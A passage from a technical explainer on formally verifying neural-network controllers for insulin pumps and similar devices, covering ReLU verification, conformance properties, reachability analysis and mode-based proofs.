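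This rules out a single method that works for every hybrid automaton, but a particular device may still be provably safe. Timed automata are decidable because a tool can sort their infinitely many clock values into finitely many groups that behave alike, which is why Jiang and colleagues could get definite answers about the pacemaker. The patient model for insulin is nonlinear and has no such guarantee. Tools for it usually cover only a limited period and somewhat overestimate the set of states the system can reach. If a tool confirms that the device is safe, that result holds for the model over that period, but a failure to confirm safety may mean either that the device is unsafe or that the overestimate was too large.

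Another option is to accept a small tolerance. Ivanov and colleagues point out that, for a wide class of hybrid automata, whether a forbidden state can be reached becomes decidable if every condition may be loosened by a chosen amount δ. The tool then reports either that the device is safe or that it would be unsafe with the conditions loosened by δ. Nothing in the body changes abruptly at exactly 70 mg/dL, so a tolerance of 0.1 mg/dL makes no clinical difference. The calculation can still take too long to be practical, though.

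## Properties that can be proved of the network alone

A trained network is much easier to analyse than the control loop it runs in. It takes a list of numbers, performs a fixed sequence of operations and returns an output, with no clock and no feedback. For the most common kind of network, a program can always determine, given enough time, whether any input in a stated region leads to a forbidden output. The corresponding problem for hybrid automata is undecidable in general.

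### How a verifier handles on/off units

That kind of network consists of the on/off units described earlier, called rectified linear units or ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, and outputs h = max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive, which gives h = z, and off otherwise, which gives h = 0. Both cases are linear, so the only difficulty is that different inputs switch different units on.

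One example is an invented dosing network with two ReLUs, for a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin. Its inputs are e, the number of units that would bring the current reading to 110 mg/dL, and p, the number of units pending. Readings can range from 60 to 360 mg/dL, so e ranges from −1 to 5, while p ranges from 0 to 4.

h1 = max(0, e − p)

h2 = max(0, e − p − 2)

dose = h1 − h2

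Suppose the specification is that the dose never exceeds 2 units. The quickest method propagates ranges through the network. Since e − p lies between −5 and 5, h1 lies between 0 and 5 and h2 between 0 and 3, so the dose lies between −3 and 5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit, because the upper bound of 5 combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and no input produces both.

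An exact method goes through the combinations of on and off:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | e − p ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < e − p ≤ 2 | e − p, so at most 2 |
| on | on | e − p > 2 | (e − p) − (e − p − 2) = 2 |
| off | on | none, since e − p cannot be both below 0 and above 2 | – |

The largest possible dose is exactly 2 units, and the limit holds.

Larger networks have too many combinations for a solver to list. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, use a standard encoding for small glucose-prediction networks. Each ReLU gets an extra variable v, which must be 0 (on) or 1 (off), and a large constant M:

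h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M·v, h ≥ 0, h ≤ M·(1 − v)

Setting v = 0 forces h = z, and setting v = 1 forces h = 0. A mixed-integer solver searches for the largest dose that satisfies all the constraints. It first lets every v take fractional values, which quickly gives an upper limit on the dose. It fixes a v at 0 or 1 only when that limit is too high to prove the property.

The choice of M matters for safety. In the second unit of the example, z runs from −7 to 3, so M must be at least 7. With M = 5, the constraints would have no solution at a reading of 60 with four units pending. The solver would skip that input without warning, so the proof would have a gap at low glucose. Range propagation can find a large enough M with little computation.

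Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for an input that breaks the property. They try on/off states for some of the units, test whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution, and use each contradiction to exclude other combinations. For example, if "h1 off, h2 on" leads to a contradiction, the solver can skip every larger combination that contains it.

The best current tools combine these ideas. They propagate linear formulas instead of numbers, which preserves the link between h1 and h2, and they split a unit into its two cases only where the bounds are still too loose. In the example, splitting h2 is enough. If h2 is off, e − p is at most 2 and so is the dose, and if h2 is on, the dose is exactly 2.

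### What current tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools on common problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One set of 186 problems concerns 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others were never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights.

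However, the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The properties of the large classifier concern small changes to single images, so each input region is tiny. The same tool solved only 38 of 60 similar problems for other image classifiers, though that set deliberately includes very hard cases.

Networks for insulin delivery are small by these standards. At four bytes per weight, the 11-kilobyte network from the second Virginia trial can hold fewer than 3,000 weights, compared with about 13,000 in each aircraft network. Size alone should not prevent verification, but the input region for a pump has to cover every plausible glucose history, and the verification tool has to support the types of unit in the network.

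Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted each tool's results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition winner had one, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, which an AI coding agent wrote in two months, had none. The organisers hope to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, anyone verifying a medical device should run at least two independent tools.

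Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a pump's processor rounds, so a dose with a proven limit of 2 units might come out at 2.0000001. This excess is clinically harmless, but the specification should leave a margin for it.

### More insulin must never raise predicted glucose

A network can be dangerous even if it only makes predictions. If the patient model inside a model predictive controller wrongly predicts that extra insulin raises glucose, the controller may respond to a forecast of low glucose by giving more insulin.

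In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) tested networks against the requirement that raising any insulin input, with all other inputs unchanged, must never raise the predicted glucose. This is a conformance property because it compares a learned model with a known law of physiology.

Each network receives seven glucose readings and seven insulin amounts, covering the past 30 minutes at five-minute intervals, and predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead. The data came from glucose sensors and pumps that people with type 1 diabetes used at home for an average of 38 days. The paper gives the number of people as 24 in one sentence and 29 two sentences later.

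| Model | Structure | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Two layers of eight ReLUs | 46 | 63% | No |
| M2 | Separate first-layer units for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | No |
| M3 | M2 with constraints on the signs of weights | 46 | 61% | Yes |
| No change | Predicts the current reading | 56 | 58% | Yes, because it ignores insulin |

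The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The three networks are almost equally accurate, so these figures don't show which of them get the effect of insulin backwards.

The requirement compares the network's predictions for two inputs, but a standard verifier considers only one input at a time. Kushner and colleagues therefore placed two identical copies of the network side by side. Both copies receive the same inputs except at one insulin position, where the second copy receives up to 0.1 unit more. A final node subtracts the first prediction from the second to give z. If the largest possible z is zero or less, the requirement holds for that position throughout the region. They repeated the calculation for all seven insulin positions.

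The shared inputs allow the outputs of the two copies to be compared for the same patient, though the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. Comparing the two output ranges separately would not show what an extra 0.1 unit does to a particular patient, since both might run from 60 to 350 mg/dL. Researchers can now state such properties directly, because the competition's 2026 input format allows several copies of a network in one specification.

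The first search allowed any glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL from one to the next. The insulin amount under test could be up to 5 units, and the other six could be up to 0.1 unit each. M1 and M2 both failed. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 unit of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. One failure of M2 involved readings of 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77. The researchers acknowledged that real patients seldom show such a zigzag.

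The researchers then repeated the search with the glucose inputs fixed to each of 10,800 histories from the patients' records, and the worst violations were nearly as large. In one of these histories, the readings were 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and 43. Raising the insulin input for 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised M2's prediction from 181.4 to 207.7 mg/dL. The drop from 72 to 43 is larger than the first search permitted, so that search excluded a history that a real sensor had recorded, although the researchers had meant it to cover all physiologically possible histories.

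The likely cause is the timing of meals, though the paper does not test this directly. People usually take a bolus just before they eat, and the food then raises their glucose. The network receives no information about meals, so it learns to predict the rise from the insulin. The researchers had removed sequences with a meal between the inputs and the predicted reading, so the misleading examples must have come from meals during the preceding half hour or meals missing from the records.

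M3 avoids the error by construction. All weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer must be zero or negative, and all later weights must be zero or positive. Whenever a training step gives a weight the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero. More insulin can then only lower the first-layer units or leave them unchanged, and the same is true of the network's output. This holds for every possible input and can be proved without a solver.

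This property does not constrain the size of insulin's effect, however. A network whose insulin weights are all zero would also pass, as the no-change forecast does. M3 responded less to insulin than M1 and M2, and a model that underestimates how far a dose will lower glucose can lead a controller to give too much. A useful specification would also require predicted glucose to fall by a minimum amount per unit of insulin within a set time.

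### Putting bounds around a model

Few physiological facts translate so neatly into the signs of weights. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, instead keep a network close to a reference model that already respects the relevant laws. They pick some representative inputs, which they call memories, and divide the input space into cells, one around each memory. For every cell they find the lowest and highest outputs of the reference model, Lo and Up. The combined model then predicts

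Lo + s·(Up − Lo)

where s is the network's output, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Whatever the weights are, the prediction stays between Lo and Up. Its distance from the reference model is at most the size of the largest cell times the reference model's steepest rate of change, so more memories give a tighter guarantee.

For insulin, the reference was a simple linear model whose insulin weights had to be negative. The networks were trained on UVA/Padova simulations to predict glucose 25 minutes ahead. Sridhar and colleagues raised the insulin in the test cases and measured how far the prediction moved in the wrong direction. The largest violation was 3.84 for an ordinary network and 3.81 for one merely penalized for violations during training. It was 0.92 with 1,000 memories and 0.18 with 2,000.

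The violation does not reach zero because a network can stay close to a model that always responds correctly and still respond incorrectly itself. Within a cell, the network's output can move the wrong way between Lo and Up, and extra insulin can push the input into a neighbouring cell with higher bounds. The guarantee also depends on how accurately Lo and Up are known. When the reference model is a black box, the researchers estimate them by sampling, which can miss the true extremes. For a linear reference model, an engineer could calculate them exactly.

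### Repairing a prosthesis controller

Repair starts from a trained network and changes its weights just enough to remove known violations. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) tries this on a powered ankle prosthesis. The network has three layers of 32 ReLUs. It receives recent angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg and outputs an ankle angle for the motor to follow. The training data came from one healthy person walking without a prosthesis.

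The method adjusts one layer at a time. A mixed-integer solver looks for new weights that satisfy the constraint on 150 chosen samples while keeping the outputs close to the training data. The three constraints tested were a limit on the ankle angle, a limit on how much that angle may change from one step to the next, and an if-then rule. This rule forbids ankle angles between 1 and 3 degrees whenever the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, as an example of a posture a clinician might consider harmful.

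The experiments compared repair with fine-tuning, which continues training on corrected examples, and with retraining from scratch. Each cell below gives the share of violations in held-out test data that the method fixed, then the share of previously safe samples that it made unsafe, averaged over 50 runs.

| Constraint | Repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle angle | 99% / 0.09% | 97% / 0.95% | 98% / 0.65% |
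| Change per step | 98% / 0.19% | 88% / 2.47% | 98% / 0.28% |
| If-then rule | 93% / 0.11% | 72% / 0.27% | 76% / 0.12% |

Repair has a clear advantage only for the if-then rule. Its formal guarantee covers only the samples given to the solver, which is why the test figures fall short of 100 per cent. In a device that takes 100 readings a second, even a 0.09 per cent error rate during ordinary walking would mean an error about every eleven seconds.

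The same healthy person then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, wearing an adapter. One test limited the angle to between −14 and 24 degrees, and another limited its rate of change. The repaired networks stayed within both limits. This is encouraging because the adapter made the gait slower and less symmetrical than in the training data, but the tests involved only one person, who does not need a prosthesis.

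Majd and colleagues also describe how to extend the guarantee to a whole input region. A verifier searches the repaired network for violations, the solver repairs them, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that none remain. The process may never finish, and repairing a single layer of up to 256 units already took as long as ten hours. For the two simple limits, a few lines of ordinary code after the network could cap the output with certainty. Repair makes more sense when a sudden cap would disturb the wearer's gait.

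### Comparing a network with the controller it imitates

The first Virginia network learned to copy a model predictive controller, and the trial reported only the average difference between their doses. A verifier could find the largest difference by giving both controllers the same inputs, subtracting one dose from the other and bounding the result over the whole input region, much as in the two-copy construction.

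In this comparison, the original controller is harder to analyze than the network because it finds each dose by solving an optimization problem. If its patient model and dose limits are linear and it minimizes a quadratic objective, the dose is piecewise linear in the inputs, like the output of a ReLU network, and a solver can in principle handle the controller and the network together. For a nonlinear controller, the engineer would need bounds on its output instead. Comparing a retrained network with the previous version is simpler, since both are networks.

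Bounding the difference on identical inputs is not enough for a closed loop. After the first step, two slightly different doses lead to slightly different glucose levels, so the controllers no longer receive the same inputs. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore use a stronger condition. For any two inputs x1 and x2 in the region, the outputs of controllers K1 and K2 must satisfy

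‖K1(x1) − K2(x2)‖ ≤ L·‖x1 − x2‖ + ε

Here ε limits how much the two networks' outputs can differ on identical inputs, and L limits how much a difference between the inputs can add. The condition is checked by merging the two networks into one that outputs both the input difference and the output difference, then running an ordinary verifier on it.

They then calculate how far apart two loops can drift. For a linear plant in which each new state is A times the old state plus B times the control action, the distance after k steps is at most

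‖B‖·ε·(1 − q^k)/(1 − q), where q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L

This bound levels off if q is below 1 and grows without limit if q is above 1. In one version of Habeeb and colleagues' rocket-landing example, q is 0.901 and the bound is 1.3 after ten steps and about 2.0 after a hundred. In another, q is 1.101 and the bound grows from 3.2 to about 30,000 over the same steps. That is too large to be useful, although the distances they measured in simulation were much smaller.

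For an insulin controller, a proven limit on the difference between the network's doses and the original controller's would rule out rare, very wrong doses. It would not show that the original controller is safe, and even a perfect copy would reproduce the original's mistakes. Small differences could also add up to harm. A network that always gave 0.03 units too much every five minutes would deliver an extra 1.44 units in four hours, enough to lower glucose by 72 mg/dL in the person from the dosing example. In practice the controller would cut later doses as glucose fell, but proving that this correction comes in time requires a model of the patient. The drift formula can't be used for this proof as it stands, because it assumes a linear plant and the body is nonlinear.

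### Stating the input region for each mode

A network can meet a requirement in one mode and fail it in another. Kushner and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for low, normal and high glucose. M1 and M2 had their smallest violations at high glucose and much larger ones at low and normal glucose. An engineer who tolerated small violations might therefore accept M1 after checking it only at high glucose, although it does worse at low glucose, where a wrong dose is most dangerous.

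The training data help explain the pattern. About 48 per cent of the readings were high and only 6 per cent were low. People with high glucose also often take a correction dose without eating, and their glucose then falls, so these examples show the true effect of insulin.

The regions for the different modes must together cover everything the device can encounter. In the separate analyses, the high glucose range stops at 300 mg/dL because the researchers treated higher values as a sign of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication. But the sensor reads up to 400 mg/dL, and a pump keeps working at those levels. The researchers' original search included these values, so the gap matters only to someone who relies on the three separate results.

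When the mode is an input to the network, each mode needs its own proof. If the two-unit dosing network had an exercise input and a limit of 0.5 units during exercise, the engineer would prove a limit of 2 units with the input fixed at 0 (no exercise) and a limit of 0.5 units with it fixed at 1 (exercise). If the input could also take values between 0 and 1, the verifier could report violations for inputs that never occur in the pump.

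Inputs also carry over between modes. For the first half hour of exercise, a network that uses the last 30 minutes of data still receives readings and doses from before the switch, so the region for exercise must include them. It is also easy to leave out unusual but realistic behaviour. Kushner and colleagues allowed only one large insulin dose per half hour, which excludes someone who takes a bolus for dinner and another for dessert 20 minutes later. M3's guarantee still covers that person because it depends only on the signs of the weights.

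A learned classifier that chooses between several networks is harder to verify. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from a database system in which a first network selects the second. Its designers found this switching inconvenient or impossible to verify with existing tools, so they trained one larger network instead. A device maker who wants to keep separate networks could prove each one safe for a wider range of inputs than its own mode covers, so that it stays safe when the classifier sends it an input by mistake.

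### A safe network in an unsafe loop

Three safety properties of the two-unit dosing network follow from its table of on/off combinations. The network never gives more than 2 units of insulin. It gives none when the reading is 110 mg/dL or lower. It never gives more than the amount needed to reach 110 mg/dL, after subtracting the insulin already pending.

Suppose the glucose reading is 210 mg/dL and no insulin is pending. The network gives 2 units, which would bring a resting person down to 110. A few minutes later the person goes for a run without entering it in the pump, and exercise makes each unit lower glucose by 75 mg/dL instead of 50. The 2 units now lower glucose by 150, to 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia.

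As glucose falls, the network correctly gives zero insulin at every check, which is the most a pump without glucagon can do. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) pairs a learned insulin controller with a simple backup that sets insulin to zero for the same reason. Only a smaller dose when glucose was at 210 would have prevented the low. Whether 2 units was too much depended on how the body would respond over the next few hours, and no property of the network alone can include that response.

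## Reachability analysis across mode changes

Whether 2 units was a safe dose at 210 mg/dL depends on how the insulin acts, whether the person runs or eats, and which mode the pump is in over the next few hours. Reachability analysis covers all these possibilities together. It starts with the set of permitted starting states and calculates every state that the controller and the patient model can reach within a given time. For a nonlinear patient model, tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain all the reachable states. If this larger set includes no forbidden states, the model is safe for that period. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

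### Flowpipes and Taylor models

Reachability tools divide time into short steps and compute an over-approximation of the set of reachable states for each step. The sequence of these sets, called a flowpipe, contains every possible run of the model.

The simplest set to compute with is a box, which gives each variable a lowest and a highest value. But a box records nothing about how the variables depend on one another, the same weakness that made range propagation too loose for the two-unit dosing network. Chen and colleagues, who verified the five-level insulin controller, therefore use Taylor models. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an error interval [a, b]. For every starting state x0 and every time t within the step, the true state x(t) satisfies

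p(x0, t) + a ≤ x(t) ≤ p(x0, t) + b

Suppose insulin under the skin drains away at 2 per cent a minute, and a person starts with between 1 and 2 units there. The exact amount after t minutes is x0·e^(−0.02t). For a five-minute step, a tool could replace this with

x0·(1 − 0.02t + 0.0002t²) + [−0.00034, 0]

The polynomial is slightly too high, and the error interval covers the difference. Because the formula still contains x0, it shows that someone who started with twice as much insulin still has about twice as much. A box would give only a range of 0.90 to 1.81 units after five minutes.

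The error grows because each step starts from the result of the previous one. In this example, the error interval is about 0.0006 wide after ten minutes, since the second step adds its own error to what remains of the first step's error. In a nonlinear model, the tool also has to drop polynomial terms above a chosen degree and widen the error interval enough to cover them.

The error interval is itself a box, and boxes grow when the equations rotate them. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. Eight such turns bring the square back to its original position, but a tool that draws a new box after each turn ends up with one 16 times as wide as the square. This growth is called the wrapping effect. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduces it inside a neural network by multiplying the successive transformations together first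 and drawing a single box at the end.

Mode changes add further error. Suppose an exoskeleton's swinging foot can land at any time between 0.48 and 0.52 seconds into a step. During that interval, part of the reachable set is in the next mode and the rest is in the old one. The tool has to find every piece of the flowpipe that touches the guard, intersect those pieces with the guard, apply the reset and combine the results into a new starting set. Each of these operations can make the set larger.

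### Verifying the five-level controller

Chen and colleagues avoid most of this cutting because their controller changes its insulin level only at the five-minute checks. The tool can evaluate the Taylor model at exactly five minutes instead of intersecting the flowpipe with a guard. Nothing else in their model switches between checks either. The simplified meal curve changes formula only at multiples of five minutes, and the equations leave out the kidney threshold. They built the following procedure on Flow*, an existing tool for nonlinear hybrid automata:

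1. Take a set of states from a waiting list, together with its insulin level.
2. Integrate the patient equations over five minutes at that level, and add the resulting flowpipe to the output.
3. Evaluate the set at the end of the five minutes.
4. Find every insulin level that the controller could choose next, given the glucose values in the set and a sensor error of up to 10 mg/dL.
5. For each such level, keep the part of the set that could have led to it and put that part on the waiting list.
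6. Merge sets on the list that belong to the same moment.

Within step 2, the tool advances by at most 0.2 minutes at a time, using polynomials of degree 3. This produces at least 25 flowpipe segments between consecutive checks and at least 3,600 over a 12-hour night.

Steps 4 and 5 involve the modes. The table shows what happens to three sets when the pump is at level i2. The pump switches from i2 to i1 if the reading is 115 or lower. All values are in mg/dL.

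| True glucose at the sensor | Sensor error | Part that moves to i1 | Part that stays at i2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112–118 | None | 112–115 | 115–118 |
| 112–118 | Up to 10 | 112–118 | 112–118 |
| 100–140 | Up to 10 | 100–125 | 105–140 |

With a perfect sensor, the split divides the first set in two. With a sensor error of up to 10, a true value of 112 may give a reading of 122 and a true value of 118 may give 108, so either insulin level is possible from every state in the set. The tool therefore has to continue the whole set twice, once for each level. In the third set, only states between 105 and 125 go into both parts.

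If every check allowed two levels, there would be 4,096 sequences of levels after one hour and about 2 × 10^43 after the night's 144 checks, far too many to compute. Merging sets with the same insulin level prevents this, because at most five sets then remain after each check and the tool has to integrate at most 720 times in the night.

Merging loses precision because the tool replaces the two sets with a box that encloses both. For example, suppose each unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. One set has glucose of 100 to 110 mg/dL with 0.3 to 0.5 units pending, and the other has 150 to 160 mg/dL with 1.3 to 1.5 units pending. In both sets, the pending insulin can lower glucose to 75 mg/dL at worst. The box also contains a state with glucose of 100 mg/dL and 1.5 units pending, which would lower glucose to 25 mg/dL. Neither set contains that state, but the proof must now account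 for it. Merging only adds states, so it cannot make an unsafe controller look safe, but it can make a safe one impossible to verify.

### Results for two sets of insulin rates

In the scenario that Chen and colleagues verified, the patient's glucose is between 120 and 160 mg/dL at time zero, when the patient eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. The controller then runs for 12 hours without further meals. They tried two sets of insulin rates, given here in the model's units.

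| | Strategy I | Strategy II |
|---|---|---|
| Rates from i0 to i4 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 |
| Glucose never below 70 mg/dL | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never above 300 mg/dL | Not proved | Proved |
| Glucose between 70 and 180 in the last two hours | Not proved | Not proved |
| Computing time without sensor error | 239 seconds | 316 seconds |
| Computing time with sensor error | 264 seconds | 223 seconds |

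For strategy I, the flowpipe exceeds 300 mg/dL, but no simulated run did. Glucose may exceed that level in rare cases, or the excess may come from the over-approximation. Strategy II gives more insulin at the middle glucose levels, which lowers the peak after the meal, and the proof shows that the extra insulin does not push glucose below 70 mg/dL later in the night. The proof covers every meal size in the range and every pattern of sensor errors up to 10 mg/dL.

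Chen and colleagues describe the morning target as violated under both strategies. A single simulated run outside the target range would establish a violation, but a flowpipe that leaves the range does not by itself, because it may contain states that never occur.

The theorem covers less than "safe overnight" suggests. Its equations use one published set of parameters, so they describe one virtual patient. The scenario gives a range for starting glucose but none for insulin already pending. It also includes no meal bolus, although a bolus that is too large for the meal is an obvious cause of low glucose in insulin users. An engineer could add both a range for pending insulin and a meal bolus, but this would make the starting sets larger.

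A more awkward gap is that the error of the simplified meal curve has no proved bound. Chen and colleagues note that a formal treatment would add an interval to the curve to cover its distance from the original equations. Their estimate of 0.03 per gram gives an interval of plus or minus 2.7 for a 90-gram meal, in an equation whose constant term is 3.73. The curve is probably much closer than that most of the time, but allowing the full error at every moment would make the flowpipe far wider, and the proof of the lower limit might fail.

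### Other work on insulin controllers

An earlier proof has nearly the opposite strengths to the five-level proof. In 2015, Sanjian Chen, Matthew O'Kelly and others published a benchmark for controlling glucose during surgery with a proportional-integral-derivative controller. They report using dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear equations, to find ranges of patient parameters and controller settings for which the controller is provably safe. The result therefore covers many patients at once instead of one, but it leaves out meals and sensor errors. Omitting meals is reasonable for surgery, since patients don't eat during an operation, but it means the result provides little evidence about a pump worn at home.

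Researchers have mostly used falsification on controllers closer to real products. Chen and colleagues describe a study of a published proportional-integral-derivative algorithm for the artificial pancreas, in which falsification found violations of three of about six properties. It found no violations of the properties that rule out prolonged low or high glucose, so those properties are neither proved nor refuted.

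In *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas*, Kumar (2016) tested the actual software of a controller whose earlier version had been through clinical trials. The program uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. It suspends the pump if the forecast is below 80 mg/dL and can add insulin if the forecast is high. Other rules limit how long a suspension may last and detect false readings that occur when the patient lies on the sensor.

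A search tool called S-TaLiRo varied 127 inputs to a simulation of this program and a virtual patient. About 120 of them were individual sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL, and the others included the size and timing of two meals and their boluses. The tool found violations of eight of the ten properties. In one, the pump resumed insulin delivery while glucose was below 70 mg/dL because a run of sensor errors made the filter forecast a rise. In another, the controller led to hypoglycaemia in a patient whose glucose would have stayed above 80 on a fixed insulin rate. The search found no case in which the controller added extra insulin while glucose was below 80. The lowest glucose at which it did so was about 90.

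Kumar considered sensor error the most important cause of the violations and called for more realistic error patterns. This affects how much weight the violations deserve, because a search that can choose 120 errors independently will find sequences that a real sensor may never produce. Still, Kumar was able to use the violations to suggest specific remedies, such as retuning the filter and requiring a minimum reading before insulin resumes. Falsification handled the entire controller program, whereas the reachability proof covered only a five-level test problem.

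### Adding a neural network to the loop

With a learned controller, the tool must also pass each set of states through the network to find the possible doses. Passing a network verifier's range of doses to a tool that integrates the patient equations usually fails, because the range does not record which dose goes with which state.

The two-unit dosing network shows how large the overestimate can be. Suppose the reading is between 110 and 210 mg/dL and no insulin is pending. The network gives exactly the dose that will bring a resting person to 110, so every starting state ends at 110. A tool that tracks only the two ranges, 110 to 210 for glucose and 0 to 2 units for the dose, must include 2 units at 110, which leads to 10 mg/dL, and no insulin at 210, which leaves glucose at 210. It therefore returns a range of 10 to 210 mg/dL.

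Ivanov and colleagues keep the connection in Verisig, their layer-by-layer rewriting of a network as a hybrid automaton. It relies on a property of the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a unit whose weighted input is z, define g(s) = σ(s·z). This function satisfies

dg/ds = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5

and at s = 1 it equals σ(z), the unit's output. The variable s acts as a clock for the calculation only, and no time passes for the patient. For z = 2, for example, g climbs from 0.5 to 0.88. When s reaches 1, a reset computes the weighted inputs of the next layer and the process repeats. Flow* can then follow the network and the plant as one automaton without knowing that part of it is a network.

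Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll up the opposite slope to build up speed. The controller had two layers of 16 units. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals because the network acts very differently from different starting points, and a single large set would have produced a useless over-approximation. The proof succeeded for 12 intervals, taking 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed for the last one, which led them to a starting position from which the car scored 88 points instead of the required 90.

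POLAR-Express instead sends Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. Multiplying polynomials by the weights is easy, and the tool replaces each unit's activation function with a polynomial and an error interval. For a ReLU whose input z is always positive or always negative, this adds no error. If z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the line 0.5z + 0.25 with an error of ±0.25 covers the ReLU, and a quadratic covers it with half that error. The result is a formula for the dose in terms of the starting state, which can be used to show that high doses occur only with high glucose.

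Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express, which they built, with six other tools. POLAR-Express gave a definite answer on every task. α,β-CROWN, which won the network-only competition, refuted two tasks but proved none when linked to Flow* only through ranges. One task was a hybrid system, a drone following a planned path whose direction changes at fixed times. POLAR-Express verified it in 13 seconds and a newer version of Verisig took 961 seconds, while the combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* had no answer after three hours.

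The comparison also revealed a more serious problem than slow tools. For a drone with 12 state variables, the sets computed by one tool, CORA, did not contain the simulated runs. An over-approximation that misses a simulated run is wrong, and any proof based on it is invalid. Checking that simulations stay inside the computed sets takes little effort, and anyone verifying a medical device should do it routinely, though passing the check does not prove the tool correct.

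None of these tasks involves a medical device, and neither do the usual benchmarks in the neural-network control category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. Those benchmarks are mostly cars, aircraft, spacecraft and pendulums. One of them, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, does switch modes, as its previous advice determines which of nine networks runs next. Four tools, one fewer than the year before, worked on 12 benchmarks in the 2026 round. Neither Verisig nor POLAR-Express took part.

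An insulin pump would be a demanding benchmark for these tools. POLAR-Express took nearly nine minutes on the 12-variable drone, which the other tools could not handle. The patient model has ten to thirteen variables, and a network that reads the last half hour of glucose values and doses adds about a dozen more, because the analysis must carry those values from one control step to the next. One night takes 144 control steps, about as many as the longest task in the comparison, which had only two variables.

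### One network for each mode

A long proof becomes easier if engineers can divide it at the mode changes. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car that steers by a laser scanner in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021). The track has straight segments and four kinds of turn, in any order, and each kind of segment is a mode. They trained one network for the ordinary right turn and another for the sharp right turn. The first network also drives the straight segments, and the controller uses mirror images of both networks for left turns.

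Each mode has a pre-region, the set of states in which the car may enter it, and a post-region, the set in which the car leaves it. The proof has to establish two conditions:

- From every state in a mode's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
- Every change of mode from a post-region leads into the pre-region of the next mode.

If the car also starts in some pre-region, it is safe on every track built from these segments. Whenever it enters a segment properly, it leaves properly and so enters the next one properly. There are nearly ten million different tracks of ten segments, but the proof needs only five arguments about modes and a check of the 25 possible handovers.

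Another set of networks, the mode predictor, infers the car's current segment from the laser scan. Its prediction can be wrong, since the scanner's range is only five metres and a sharp turn looks like a straight from far away. Ivanov and colleagues therefore apply the first condition to the complete controller, including the predictor and every network it might select by mistake. The car may steer by the wrong network for a while as long as it still reaches the post-region. Verification of medical devices that infer the user's activity also needs to cover the predictor and its possible mistakes.

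For the proof, Ivanov and colleagues divided the pre-region of each turn into 1,000 pieces, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. The four turns would take about 19 days on their 80-core machine if every core handled one piece at a time. Only about 5 per cent of the time went into passing sets through the networks. Much of the rest went into branching, because the tool has to follow separate cases whenever the predictor might choose different modes or a laser ray might hit different walls. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches.

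Late switching accounts for much of this computation. The controller takes a reading every tenth of a second, so it can detect a new segment up to a tenth of a second late, after the car has moved about 25 centimetres. If it could switch exactly when the car entered the segment, 20 pieces per turn would have been enough instead of 1,000. Delays in insulin delivery are far longer relative to the controller's steps. A pump that takes 25 minutes to detect a meal makes five dosing decisions in the wrong mode.

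For an insulin pump, the pre-region of a night mode might allow glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL with at most one unit of insulin pending, and the evening mode would have to end with the patient in that state. The car changes mode only at the end of a segment, after the previous network has had time to bring it into position, but a pump user can press the exercise button at any moment, including just after a large bolus. The post-region of the ordinary mode is therefore every state that can occur in it, and the pre-region of the exercise mode must contain all of them. From some of these states, even zero insulin may not prevent hypoglycaemia during a run. In that case no exercise network could be verified, and the engineer would have to limit boluses in the ordinary mode or change the specification, for example by assuming that the user eats something before running.

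### Difficulties that learning adds at a mode change

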